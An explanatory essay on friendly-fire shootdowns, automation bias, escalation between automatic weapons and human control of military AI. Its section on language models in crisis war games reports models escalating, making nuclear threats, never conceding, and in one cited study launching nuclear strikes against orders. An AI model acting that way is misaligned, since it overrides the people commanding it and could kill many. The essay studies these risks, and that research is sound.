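The usual remedy for an automatic weapon's mistakes is a person who must approve each shot or can veto it, but people can make the same mistakes. In 1988 and 2020 people decided to fire missiles that destroyed airliners. In 2024 a US captain decided to fire at two US jets, and a fighter pilot probably did the same over Kuwait in 2026.

| Incident | What the machine displayed | What the person believed | Time to decide |
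|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian IFF code | A fighter was diving at the ship | About 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| Flight 752, 2020 | A target that seemed to be approaching Tehran | It was a cruise missile | 10 to 45 seconds |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Tracks without reliable IFF information | They were Houthi cruise missiles | Not public |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Not public | Not public, possibly that the jets were Iranian | Not public |

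### A correct display and a wrong decision

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft. About seven minutes later the ship's captain, Will Rogers, authorised the launch of two missiles, which destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

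Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry compared what the crew remembered with the data the ship's Aegis system had recorded. Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing through about 12,000 feet and sending a civilian code. But sailors told the captain it was an F-14 fighter, descending and speeding up. One of them had read a military code, probably because he had left his identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment pointed at the airport, where it could pick up a military aircraft on the ground.

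Captain Rogers had time to question this. An officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers acknowledged him. Commander David Carlson, on the nearby frigate USS Sides, had concluded that the aircraft was not a threat. USS Stark had been attacked fourteen months earlier, and Fogarty thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the data without realising it.

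In this case the human operators introduced an error that the system had not made. Aegis was not in its automatic mode, and it is unclear whether it would have fired in that mode, since its rules might well have excluded a climbing aircraft at that height.

### Flight 752 and the missing reply

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The crew was operating a Tor, a short-range missile launcher with its own radar, and expected an American attack.

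Iran's civil aviation authority said in its 2021 final report that the crew had moved the launcher and not realigned it. The bearings on its display were wrong by 107 degrees, so an aircraft climbing away from the airport appeared to be coming towards the city. The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message didn't get through. He fired a missile without permission and a second about 30 seconds later.

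According to that report, about 45 seconds passed between detection and the first launch. An Iranian commander had said earlier that the operator had ten seconds to decide. Both figures could be correct if the commander counted only the time after the operator had failed to reach the centre.

The procedures required a second person's approval, but they failed because the operator got no reply and took that as a reason to decide for himself. Canadian investigators also blamed senior officials for leaving the airspace open to airliners while air-defence crews were on high alert. The operator did not know about the misalignment, so he could have looked at his display for several more minutes without learning that it was wrong.

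### Two missiles from the Gettysburg

The Gettysburg is an Aegis cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes. Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, after a Houthi attack with drones and cruise missiles, the ship fired at two F/A-18s that were about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The crew of the first jet ejected just before a missile hit it. The pilot of the second switched on his afterburners, and a missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind him.

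TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which describes the Navy's inquiry, lists an unlucky combination of faults. The cruiser's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had failed intermittently for weeks, and the sailors on duty didn't know it wasn't working. The data link that shared aircraft positions between units kept dropping out. A radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar. The cruiser had also reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the launches.

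The captain therefore had poor information, but the inquiry still blamed him. It said the decision to shoot was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" and that he could have understood and reduced the faults beforehand. The Navy replaced him just over a month later.

The second launch is harder to excuse than the first. The second jet was about a minute behind, and its crew saw the first missile explode before the cruiser launched the second. People had been calling for the cruiser to cease fire, but the cruiser's crew ignored the calls or didn't hear them.

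### Kuwait: blaming the machine too soon

On 2 March 2026, three US F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait during Iranian attacks, and all six aircrew ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many took to mean a missile battery. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported a general consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible and linked the incident to the debate over automated weapons.

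By then the Wall Street Journal had reported a different explanation. Three people familiar with the initial reports said that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three jets (Rogoway, 2026, in The War Zone). Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace at the time. CENTCOM's wording doesn't contradict the Journal's account, since a fighter can be part of a country's air defences.

Unverified video supports the fighter explanation, as it appears to show the two types of aircraft close together. The explosion also looked small for a large surface-to-air missile. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) suggested that the missiles were heat-seeking. The F-15E has no sensor to detect such missiles, which would explain why one jet flew straight and level until it was hit.

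The F/A-18 can query another aircraft's IFF automatically, but a missing reply should not have been enough to justify firing. Standard Western procedure is then to identify the aircraft by eye. The "SHOOT" cue on the jet's display means only that the target is within the missile's range. In *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026), a former F/A-18 pilot said he had no idea how anyone could make this mistake. He could imagine one accidental launch, but not three. His best guess was that a ground controller had given the pilot the wrong target and the pilot had "seen what he wanted to see".

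In June, Iranian pilots offered another possible cause. They said on state television that they had bombed a US base in Kuwait from very low altitude and that the raid had confused the defenders (Binnie, 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*). They have an obvious interest in saying so, but CENTCOM had also mentioned attacks by Iranian aircraft. If the Kuwaiti pilot knew that enemy jets were nearby, the mistake is a little easier to understand.

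No final inquiry is public as of early December. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still cites only CENTCOM's statement, and Binnie calls the single-fighter account uncorroborated. But that account is much better supported than the Patriot explanation, for which nobody has published direct evidence.

Another case followed on 4 December, when a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The pilot survived, and the military is still investigating. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon will now use "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire".

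### Experiments on automation bias

According to Kahn and colleagues, automation bias (trusting a machine over other evidence) causes errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine didn't alert them, and errors of commission, where they follow its wrong advice.

In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested whether people catch a computer's errors. Eighty students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer that announced when they needed to respond. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the computer could be wrong. When the computer failed to announce an event, its users responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the computer gave advice that the gauges contradicted, its users followed the advice about 65 percent of the time.

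In a 1998 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, professional pilots who received a false engine-fire warning shut down the engine, even though the other instruments showed no fire. About two-thirds of the pilots later remembered supporting signs that had never appeared. Sailors on the Vincennes likewise remembered a descent that wasn't in the recorded data.

Later experiments have studied more realistic decisions:

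| Experiment | Task | Effect of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, 2023 | 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with advice supposedly from AI | Accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% for the least experienced and from 82% to 46% for the most |
| Holbrook and colleagues, 2024 | 558 people in two studies chose whether a simulated drone should fire | When a robot disagreed at random, people changed their minds in 58% of cases in one study and about 67% in the other |
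| Qazi and colleagues, 2025 | 44 doctors diagnosed written cases with a language model's advice | Planted errors cut scores by 14 percentage points |

Colin Holbrook's drone experiment is the closest to a weapon crew's job. Participants briefly saw pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of them was marked. Their first answers were right about 70 percent of the time, but their accuracy fell to about 50 percent after a robot gave them worthless advice.

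These percentages probably don't carry over directly to weapons, because the participants weren't in danger and the experimenters planted far more errors than a good system makes. But rarer errors may be harder to catch. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people supervise an automatic monitor while doing other tasks. People caught 82 percent of the monitor's failures when its reliability kept changing but only 33 percent when it stayed constant. Supervisors may therefore stop checking a machine that has worked well for months.

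Knowing more about AI seems to help somewhat. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, but this tendency levelled off among those who knew more.

### Has automation emptied human control of meaning?

Bode and Watts call human control of air defences "meaningless", partly because operators have no chance to deliberate and partly because militaries have weakened that control over the decades by handing one task after another to machines. They think this gradual handover has created an unspoken norm that a minimal human role is acceptable, and they want international law to require meaningful control.

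They say control is meaningful only if the operator understands how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, knows enough about the surrounding situation, and can question the machine's choice. The Tor operator didn't know that his display was misaligned, and the Gettysburg's crew didn't know that the ship's IFF had failed. Both cases fit the argument well, as do the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

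The Vincennes case fits this pattern less well. The captain had almost four minutes, and a screen in the same room showed the correct altitude. He was overloaded, as Bode and Watts would expect, but he was also fighting gunboats and listening to frightened people. He still made the decision himself. If the reports from Kuwait are right, the pilot there had even more control, since each missile needed a separate press of the trigger.

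The historical part of the argument is also hard to prove, because people made deadly mistakes when they controlled every shot. On the night of 11 July 1943, Allied gunners off Sicily fired on 144 transport planes carrying American paratroopers, and 23 of the planes were lost. In 1994, two US F-15 pilots over Iraq misidentified two US Army helicopters by sight and shot them down, killing 26 people. Human control may well have lost some of its meaning since the 1940s, but these cases give reason to doubt that restoring it would by itself reduce errors.

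### Did the Army and Navy train different mistakes?

Kahn and colleagues put more weight on organisations. They describe the Army as biased towards the system when using Patriot, and the Navy as biased towards the human when using Aegis. Patriot crews trusted a wrong label in 2003. In 1988 the crew of the Vincennes, which used Aegis, disregarded correct data from the system. These habits seem to have changed the kind of error more than they prevented errors.

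The comparison doesn't show which service does better overall. The Navy's approach led to 290 deaths in one incident, and Patriot killed three allied aircrew in 2003, but nobody has published how many tracks each system's crews examined. The jobs also differ, because a battery waiting for ballistic missiles usually has less time than a ship watching an aircraft climb.

A comparison with other Navy ships is more convincing. More than 30 US warships had taken part in sustained combat around the Red Sea by the time the Navy published its inquiry, and the IFF fault was not confined to the Gettysburg. But the Gettysburg had operated with its carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and it had missed the planning for that night's strikes. A senior officer also told TWZ that the cruiser lacked "forceful backup", the Navy's term for sailors speaking up firmly when they think a superior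 is wrong. These differences could explain why this crew failed when others with similar equipment didn't, though one ship is too few to prove it.

### Did procurement set the operators up to fail?

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that many military accidents begin when contractors design software without enough input from the people who will use it. Under the traditional "waterfall" method, a contractor fixes the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the system in sequence. Operators usually get to comment near the end, when big changes are expensive.

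Ding expects this to cause accidents in three ways. The screens and controls may be confusing, the designers may not foresee how people will use the system, and users may report faults too late for them to be fixed. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions were made at the concept stage. Hawley told him about an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

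The Vincennes case is some of the best evidence for this argument. The captain's large screens showed where the aircraft was but not its altitude. Sailors had to work out whether it was climbing from a series of numbers on a small display. Aegis also changed the aircraft's track number during the engagement and reused the old number for a distant US aircraft. Some later analysts think that someone asked about the old number and got the US aircraft's altitude, though this is unproven.

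The Gettysburg's IFF fault also supports Ding. Navy officers said the problem affected Aegis ships generally, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in the system. The shared fault explains why many ships were at risk, but the crew's training and preparation better explain why only the Gettysburg fired at its own jets that night.

The available evidence on Flight 752 offers little support for Ding's argument. A better design might have warned the crew about the misaligned launcher, but there is no public account of how the Tor's designers consulted its users. Ding's evidence that the remedy works is also limited. He contrasts the accidents with one favourable case, the software that the US military used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which developers kept revising with its users. That software managed flights rather than weapons.

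### What a supervisor needs

More time helps only if the supervisor can use it to learn something. The Vincennes' captain could have asked someone to read the altitude aloud twice, ten seconds apart. The Tor operator had no working link to his headquarters, so he had no such check. Kahn and colleagues mention an extreme example, the British Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 branch managers. Prosecutors had months to question the software and still trusted it.

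The second source of information also has to be independent of the first. An officer who looks at the same radar track as the computer can catch a typing error but not a misaligned radar. A camera, another ship's radar or a list of expected flights would be better, if the officer knows which of them are working. The simplest improvement on the Gettysburg might have been a prominent warning that its IFF was unreliable. Someone must also be assigned to read such warnings, or they may be ignored, as the emails at Knight Capital were.

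Crews should practise with a computer that is sometimes wrong. When the advice in the mammogram experiment was wrong, the most experienced radiologists resisted it more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still gave the wrong answer more than half the time. Airports already test their screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. Commanders could similarly include friendly aircraft labelled hostile in exercises and record how many the crew refused to shoot at. This would directly measure how often crews catch the computer's errors, and repeating it would remind them that the computer makes mistakes.

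A supervisor needs the authority to refuse and a rule for what happens when nobody answers. An officer on the Vincennes said the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but the ship still fired. The captain of the Sides disagreed with the Vincennes but had no effective way to intervene. The Tor operator was required to wait for approval, but he had reason to think that waiting might get people killed. A crew will follow that rule under pressure only if commanders have accepted beforehand that some real missiles may get through and have promised not to punish the person who waited.

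### When more people make the defence worse

The strongest argument for less human involvement is that a supervisor also rejects some real threats, or approves the shot too late. Let F be the number of friendly aircraft that the machine would shoot at and H the number of real missiles. If the supervisor rejects a share c of the false targets and wrongly stops a share r of the real ones, then

aircraft saved = cF

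missiles let through = rH

Suppose the machine makes two mistakes, as Patriot did in 2003, and the supervisor catches half of them but also blocks one in ten engagements against real threats. Both of the supervisor's rates are guesses.

| Real missiles | Aircraft saved | Missiles let through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 9 (as in 2003) | 1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 |

A human supervisor is clearly worth having against one missile. Against nine, whether the supervisor helps depends on what the missiles would hit. Against 1,000, the supervisor does far more harm than good unless most of the missiles are heading for empty ground.

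A heavy attack would probably make the supervisor less effective as well. If 30 missiles appear within a minute and an officer needs ten seconds to check each one, the officer can check six. The system must either fire at the other 24 without a check or let them through. Approving targets as a group is faster, but the officer then doesn't judge each one and could easily miss an aircraft among them.

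Human approval may keep up with larger attacks than its critics suggest, since US Patriot crews were still approving their shots during Iran's attacks in 2026. Commanders who expect a mass attack can also sometimes clear friendly aircraft from the area, which reduces mistakes without slowing any launch.

A reasonable compromise is to let a battery engage fast-falling ballistic missiles automatically, which poses little risk to aircraft, but require a person's approval to fire at anything that flies like an aircraft. This rule would have required approval in all four cases in this section, and people approved those shots anyway, so it would work only with better information and training. It also doesn't solve the problem of attack drones, which can arrive by the hundred and fly at the speed of a light aircraft.

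## Have automatic responses ever escalated a conflict?

There is no public record of an automatic response starting a war or a major exchange of fire. Most automatic defences have had little chance to start one, because they only destroy incoming weapons, and shooting down a missile gives the side that fired it no attack to retaliate for. Systems that strike back at the attacker are a greater worry, particularly if the attacker has similar systems.

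### How a flash war could start

A flash war is a conflict that escalates within seconds or minutes because two automatic systems keep responding to each other. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes a hypothetical crisis in which two countries' swarms of armed drones are close together. Each swarm has to react to signs of an attack in a fraction of a second or risk destruction. One swarm's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame, and the swarm opens fire. The other swarm detects the real shots and fires back.

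Neither country could test this encounter beforehand, because each would need the other's software. Testing each system separately isn't enough, since parts that work as designed can combine badly. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) describes a planned test in which a US Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software substituted a live missile that was in a better position.

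Spirals between programs do happen in civilian life. In April 2011 two sellers' pricing programs drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round therefore raised the price by about 27 percent, even though one seller was undercutting the other. Nobody bought the book, and a seller eventually intervened.

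Stock exchanges can pause everyone's trading at once, as the Chicago exchange did in the 2010 crash. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, points out that battlefields have no such circuit breakers. Competition also discourages countries from slowing down alone. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal decisions to machines only for things that happen faster than humans can react. He conceded that a rival more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider.

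### A simple model

Suppose country A fires x shells at country B. B returns b times what it thinks it received, and A then returns a times what it thinks it received. After n full rounds, A is firing

x × (ab)ⁿ

The exchange dies out if the product ab is below 1 and grows if ab is above 1. The table starts with an attack of 10 shells.

| How the countries respond | Product | A's fire after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
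|---|---|---|---|
| Both return 0.9 times what they receive | 0.81 | 3 | 1 |
| A returns 0.6 times, B 1.5 times | 0.90 | 6 | 3 |
| Both return 0.9 times, but overestimate incoming fire by 20% | 1.17 | 22 | 47 |
| Both return 1.1 times | 1.21 | 26 | 67 |
| Both return 1.1 times, but A never fires more than 20 | 1.21 at first | 20 | 20 |

Two restrained countries can cause a spiral if they both overestimate the attacks they receive. In the third row, each intends to fire back less than it received, but the exchange still grows. One aggressive country isn't enough to cause a spiral if the other is restrained.

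A false alarm starts the same process as a real attack. Suppose both countries fire back 0.9 times as many shells as they detect, and B's radar shows 10 shells that don't exist. B fires 9, A replies with about 8, and the exchange continues until they have fired about 90 real shells between them.

A delay leaves the product unchanged but gives people time to intervene. Ten full rounds take 200 seconds if each response takes ten seconds, but a whole day if each takes 72 minutes, as South Korea's did in August 2015. However, if the delay is long, the other side may mistake a late reply for a fresh attack.

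A ceiling on the size of each response stops the growth, even if only one country has it. If A never fires more than 20 shells at a time, B never fires more than 22. But they could keep exchanging these volleys indefinitely. A limit on the total number of shells would end the automatic exchange, much as an exposure cap stops a faulty trading program, and a person would then have to approve any further fire. A total limit would suit return fire better than interceptors, because an enemy could make a missile defence reach its limit and then attack.

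The fixed multiples are the model's least realistic feature. A country that fears losing its weapons may suddenly use all of them, and leaders who want to avoid a war may not retaliate when attacked.

### The closest cases

The closest case to an automatic response escalating a conflict occurred in 2003, when a Patriot battery in automatic mode locked its radar onto an F-16, which fired on the battery in response. But a pilot made the decision to fire, the Patriot didn't fire back, and both belonged to the same side.

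Israeli tanks fired into Gaza after a false alarm by Iron Dome in 2018, but people ordered that fire. *Price, Walker and Wiley* describe a fictional full flash war between the United States and China, set in May 2024.

This record is fairly good evidence that automatic interception seldom starts wars, since dozens of countries have had such defences for years. It is much weaker evidence about automatic retaliation, because armies have generally kept people in charge of return fire, so two automatic systems have rarely, if ever, been able to fire on each other. A brief exchange of attacks between drones or computer networks could also have stayed secret.

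### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union designed Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if an American nuclear strike had killed its leaders. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes disagreement about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most accounts, Perimeter looked for signs of a nuclear attack and, if it found them, tried to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it passed launch authority to local commanders and fired rockets that broadcast the order to launch.

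In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman reported that Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter and rejected it. In the system they chose, somebody had to switch Perimeter on in a crisis, and a few officers in a deep bunker made the final decision. On this account, Perimeter could give those officers the authority to launch but could not start a nuclear war by itself.

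Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who trusted it to retaliate if they were killed could check a warning before launching. Without that trust, leaders who expected to die in the first strike had a strong reason to launch as soon as a warning arrived. But a nuclear accident combined with a communications failure could still have looked like a successful strike on Moscow, and the officers in the bunker would have had few ways to tell the difference.

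*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that countries are less likely to automate nuclear weapons dangerously if they are confident they could retaliate after a first strike. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it lacked that confidence, which fits this argument.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that a real first strike would have used far more missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed the attack. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the false alarm.

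Popular accounts probably overstate Petrov's role, often crediting him alone with preventing a nuclear war. He couldn't launch anything, and his superiors would still have had to decide what to do. But they would have had only minutes, at a very tense time. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

Petrov could doubt the machine because he had his own idea of what an attack would look like. The Tor operator near Tehran in 2020 had no comparable reason to doubt his display, because he was expecting a cruise missile and thought he saw one. Any single alarm in Petrov's case was also far more likely to be false than real, because no country had ever launched a nuclear missile at another.

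Altmann and Sauer credit human reasoning for the peaceful end of this and other Cold War false alarms, one of which began when someone fed a training tape into a warning system. Leveson thinks conservative engineering deserves most of the credit. In 1983 both probably helped. The engineering failed to prevent the false alarm, but the designers had not connected Oko directly to the missiles, so a person had time to doubt the alarm.

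Better warning software might produce fewer false alarms but make the remaining ones more dangerous, because a future officer might trust it more than Petrov trusted Oko. Developers would also have to train the software on simulated attacks, for lack of real ones.

A system can detect a missile correctly and still be wrong to retaliate. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. Nobody died, and Pakistan protested without firing back. An automatic system that answered each missile with another would have started an exchange of fire over an accident.

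### MonsterMind and the problem of framing

In August 2014 *Wired* published an interview with Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked secret files from the US National Security Agency. He said an agency program called MonsterMind would recognise foreign cyberattacks from patterns in internet traffic and block them automatically, and that it could also strike back without human involvement. The agency has not publicly confirmed this, and there is no public evidence that MonsterMind ever retaliated.

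Snowden objected that attackers can hide their location. Someone in China could attack through computers in Russia, he said, and the United States might then hit a Russian hospital. Russia would see an unprovoked American attack and might respond, while the real attacker remained untouched.

Past cases would be a poor guide to how often this might happen. Attackers already use other people's computers to avoid being caught. If they knew a machine would strike back at the apparent source, they could also do this to get the United States to attack their enemy. This is a more dangerous version of tricking Defender into disabling its owner's accounts. Blocking traffic from the apparent source is much safer, since a mistake does less damage and is easy to reverse.

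Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, say defenders are automating their responses to keep up with attacks like the largely AI-run spying campaign of 2025. They treat escalation as a risk, mainly because advances in AI also give more people the means to attack.

### A war game with autonomous forces

The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, ran a war game in which people played countries in an East Asian crisis and commanded forces with autonomous weapons. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) reported that the speed of these weapons led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their forces had in order to show resolve. In the model above, raising autonomy would shorten the delay just when people most needed it.

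People had to imagine how the machines would behave, so the game is better evidence of how commanders might use autonomous weapons than of how often those weapons would make mistakes. Wong and colleagues recommended running more games with other scenarios and checking whether new weapons could cause escalation.

### Language models in crisis games

Since 2024, researchers have also run crisis games played entirely by language models. Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five models. In each game, one model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated early on, including in games that began without an attack. GPT-4-Base escalated most, and was the only one of the five not trained with human feedback.

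*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that violent and nuclear actions were rare. It adds that Xu and colleagues got similar results from 12 newer models in 2025 and found that models could launch nuclear strikes against orders.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that calls to restrict such models are premature. They repeated part of the experiment with one small model. Making its answers less random cut the average escalation score by 48 percent, and telling it to consider ways to de-escalate cut the score by 57 percent.

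That instruction also reduced nuclear actions to zero, but the ten original games had included only about six, which could all have come from one or two games. The scoring ignored whether countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95 percent of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or sent other nuclear signals. The models could make eight kinds of concession, from a minor one to complete surrender, but never made any. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, but became far more aggressive when it was about to lose at a deadline.

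Payne's games included random accidents that replaced a player's chosen action with a more extreme one. The opponent saw the action but didn't know it was accidental. Accidents twice turned choices by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war. In both cases the model had already chosen an extreme step, either a wide nuclear campaign or a final nuclear warning, so the accident made its action only slightly more extreme. A third all-out war was a deliberate choice by Gemini.

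*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game in which each player repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing. Attacking a peaceful opponent gave the best result, and the first attack ended the game.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players who could exchange messages | 42.5% |
| Two players, no messages | 65% |
| Three players, no messages | 81.3% |
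| Two players, no messages, known number of turns | 100% |

These results are about striking first. A single attack ended the game, so players could not retaliate back and forth. Messages reduced the number of wars even though players were free to lie.

The largest test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models asked for advice on single decisions. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, but threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent. When the researchers asked a model the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

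Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, but Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–Chinese crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive. But a game can make escalation look more attractive than it would to a leader whose own city might be destroyed.

All these studies apply mainly to language models that advise commanders or plan operations. They have little bearing on a Phalanx gun, which applies a few fixed tests and doesn't decide whether to threaten anyone. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently. The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found is still a good reason to ask such a model the same question several times before relying on its advice.

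### Does interception make retaliation less likely?

An interception can prevent escalation by leaving a government with fewer deaths to avenge. Suppose two countries each return 1.5 times the damage they suffer, so that damage grows by a factor of 2.25 with each full round of retaliation. If one of them intercepts 90 percent of what the other fires, the factor falls to 0.225 and the exchange soon dies out. Interception makes no difference, however, if governments respond to the number of missiles fired at them rather than to the damage.

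Attacks on US forces in the Middle East suggest that how strongly a country retaliates depends a lot on the damage it suffers. Between October 2023 and late January 2024, Iran-backed militias attacked American forces more than 150 times. Many of their drones and rockets missed or were shot down, no American soldier died, and the United States responded with occasional limited strikes. On 28 January a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. Five days later the United States hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

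Israel's responses to Iran in 2024 follow the same pattern. In April, almost all of Iran's drones and missiles failed or were intercepted, and Israel replied with a small strike near Isfahan. In October, dozens of missiles got through, and Israel replied with several waves of air strikes on Iranian air defences and missile factories. But the October attack was also Iran's second in six months, and Israel had badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah since the first.

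A missile defence may reduce the pressure to retaliate even if it doesn't work well. In 1991 the United States sent Patriot batteries to Israel partly to persuade it not to retaliate against Iraq, and Israel stayed out of the war. Patriot may have intercepted very few of the Scuds, so its value probably lay in reassuring the public. American diplomatic pressure also helped to restrain Israel.

The opposing argument is that good defences make leaders more willing to start a conflict. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues that drones create a similar "moral hazard" because they let a country use force without risking its own people. Israel had some of the world's best missile defences when it attacked Iran in June 2025 and February 2026. It had other reasons to attack, but its leaders would probably have hesitated longer if they had expected most of Iran's missiles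 to get through.

Interception probably lowers the pressure to retaliate straight after an attack, but its effect on the number of wars is much less clear. These cases also do not show whether an automatic mode restrains retaliation better than a crew that approves each shot, since both prevent deaths only if they hit the target.

### What the United States and China have said

All of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping jointly affirmed this principle in November 2024.

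During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

A broader statement followed President Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen that November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed on human involvement in all military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

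Bessent's wording leaves the scope of the understanding unclear. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" made by "SI", or superintelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI, but also that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Shooting down a missile with an automatic gun involves a military decision but is hardly a major action, and the gun's decades-old software may not count as advanced AI at all. The understanding therefore probably doesn't restrict existing automatic defences. It might not prevent the small first exchanges of a flash war either, unless somebody counts them together as one major action.

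Limits on autonomous weapons would also be hard to verify. Altmann and Sauer point out that a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one can look identical and may differ only by a single software setting. They suggest fitting weapons with secure recorders that log what the sensors detected and what the operator ordered. An international body could examine these records after a suspected violation. That could help to establish who or what had fired, but only after the event.

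The crisis channel could be useful sooner, because it would let one country tell the other that a launch was an accident. Pakistan learned that the Indian missile was an accident only when India admitted it two days later. Even a much faster call would take minutes to arrange, so it could interrupt an exchange like the one in Korea in 2015 but not ten rounds of fire in 200 seconds.
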